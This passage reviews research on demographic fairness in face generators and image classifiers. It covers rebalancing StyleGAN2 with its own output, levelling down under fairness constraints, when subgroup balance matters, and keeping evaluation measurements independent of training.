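These are the largest gains for small groups in any of the generator experiments described here. Whether overall quality fell depends on the metric. Overall FID worsened from 9.49 to 11.28 when the term covered all photographs, to 13.46 when it covered the bald group, and to 14.43 when it covered the eyeglasses group, but overall precision and recall improved in all three cases. Yu concludes that FID is not a gold standard.

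The group-specific models are harder to recommend without further tests. Yu reports each one's precision and recall for its own group and for the whole dataset, but not for the other small groups. A model tuned for people with eyeglasses might do worse on bald people with little change in the overall figures.

### Rebalancing a face generator with its own output

Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, changed the training data instead. They started from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, in which about 69 per cent of the people are white and 4 per cent Black. They used an ethnicity classifier to pick out generated faces from each of six groups, then searched around the inputs that had produced those faces to find more. They then trained a new StyleGAN2 on the resulting balanced set of 13.5 million images, all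 of them generated.

The researchers measured imbalance as the straight-line distance between the six groups' shares and an even split. It fell from 0.453 to 0.095, and nearly all the improvement came from the balanced data. They also designed a loss that penalises a batch when some group's share is below one sixth, but adding it to ordinary training left the imbalance at 0.450. Their algorithm counts the classifier's top label for each image. A small change to the generator rarely changes that count, so the loss probably provides almost no gradient.

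FID against the original photographs worsened from 4.60 to 27.17, but Jain, Memon and Togelius point out that FID depends on the demographic mix as well as on quality. It ranged from 12 to 60 between real FFHQ photographs of two different ethnic groups, compared with 1.76 between two sets of photographs of white people. A perfectly balanced generator would therefore score badly against an unbalanced reference set.

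The demographic mix probably doesn't explain the whole increase in FID. Balancing moves about half the images from white people to other groups. If groups differ mainly in their average features, this shifts the overall average by half the distance between groups and adds a quarter of the FID between them, or roughly 3 to 15 points. Recall also fell from 43 to 10 per cent. A change in proportions alone should not cause that, because a few samples are usually enough to cover a group.

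A second experiment avoids the reference problem by using an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, so the researchers could compare the output with the full balanced collection. Rebalancing improved FID from 11.13 to 6.32, close to the 4.36 of a model trained on all the balanced data. Recall still fell, from 44 to 39 per cent. The method corrected the groups' shares but lost some variety, as one would expect when a model learns only from another model's output.

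### Levelling down

Equality can also come from making results worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CelebA using a range of published fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal error rates. Compared with ordinary training, these methods made the results for men and women more alike but lowered accuracy for both groups, not just the better-served one.

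Their explanation, like Sagawa and colleagues', begins with networks that fit the training data almost perfectly. Both groups have close to zero error on that data, so a requirement of equal error is already met and can't improve anything. The gap appears on new photographs because the network generalises better to one group than to the other. Many common fairness scores compare only error rates, so a classifier that answers at random gets a perfect score, and making a classifier less accurate can improve its score.

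Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error and collecting more data for that group. Their method finds the group that does worst on held-out photographs and uses a GAN to generate more training images of it. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the attribute to be recognised, the method raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. With only men and women as groups and a smaller training set, both accuracies rose slightly.

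The VP model's recall is a mild case of the same thing in a generator. The gap between men and women fell from 4.2 to 0.2 points, and reporting only that would make the result look like an unqualified success.

### When balancing the data helps

Collecting more data for a group does not always improve a model's accuracy on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of constant size in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For some groups the share made no difference. For example, a chest X-ray classifier was as accurate on older patients when fine-tuned only on younger patients as when fine-tuned only on older ones. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging view or procedure raised the groups' accuracy by about 3 points.

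The researchers explain this by how far apart the groups are in the network's internal representation. If images with the same diagnosis look alike to the network whichever group they come from, examples of one group teach it about the other. For a classifier whose last layer alone is retrained, they proved that

$$|\Delta A_k| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta A|$$

where $\Delta A_k$ and $\Delta A$ are the changes in the group's accuracy and in overall accuracy when the mix of training data changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the groups' representations for the same label. In an experiment with coloured digits, a classifier of odd and even numbers needed no examples of a particular colour, but it did need examples of each range of digits.

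Balancing may matter more for generators than for classifiers. A classifier of lung disease can ignore differences in appearance between groups, but a generator has to reproduce them. Lee and colleagues found that recall fell as a group got smaller, which fits this explanation, though nobody seems to have tested Alloula and colleagues' explanation on a generator.

### Keeping some measurements out of training

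A measurement that guides training is no longer an independent check on the result. In the rebalancing of StyleGAN2, DeepFace selected the training images, and the paper's main text names no other classifier for measuring the final shares of faces. When a group is rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the samples it assigns to that group. If a new generator faithfully reproduced those samples, its output would measure as balanced with the same classifier, but a different classifier or a human rater could expose the error.

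Choosing a checkpoint introduces a smaller version of this problem. If a group's true accuracy is 88 per cent at all of 20 checkpoints, and each check uses 500 new photographs, the highest of the 20 measurements will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Reusing the same photographs for every check reduces the spread between checkpoints, but the chosen checkpoint still needs to be measured on a separate set.

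The check should also use a different kind of measurement from the one that training targeted. If Vérine and colleagues had reported only the denoising losses, for example, they would have missed the remaining gaps in precision and recall. In StarGAN, worst-group training on the reconstruction loss would not stop the generator from lightening a group's skin, because the generator can hide information about the original tone in the edited image and use it for the reconstruction. Developers could add a penalty for changes in skin brightness, but they would need something else, such as human raters, to judge whether people still looked like themselves.

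Developers can also hold out a whole group. If they have labels for six groups, they could run worst-group training on five and check whether results for the sixth improve or worsen as the others improve. They would repeat the test with each group in turn, then train the final model on all six, because leaving a group out of the final model's objective would be unfair to it. This takes seven training runs instead of one, but it is the only one of these checks that gives any indication of what happens to groups nobody has labelled.
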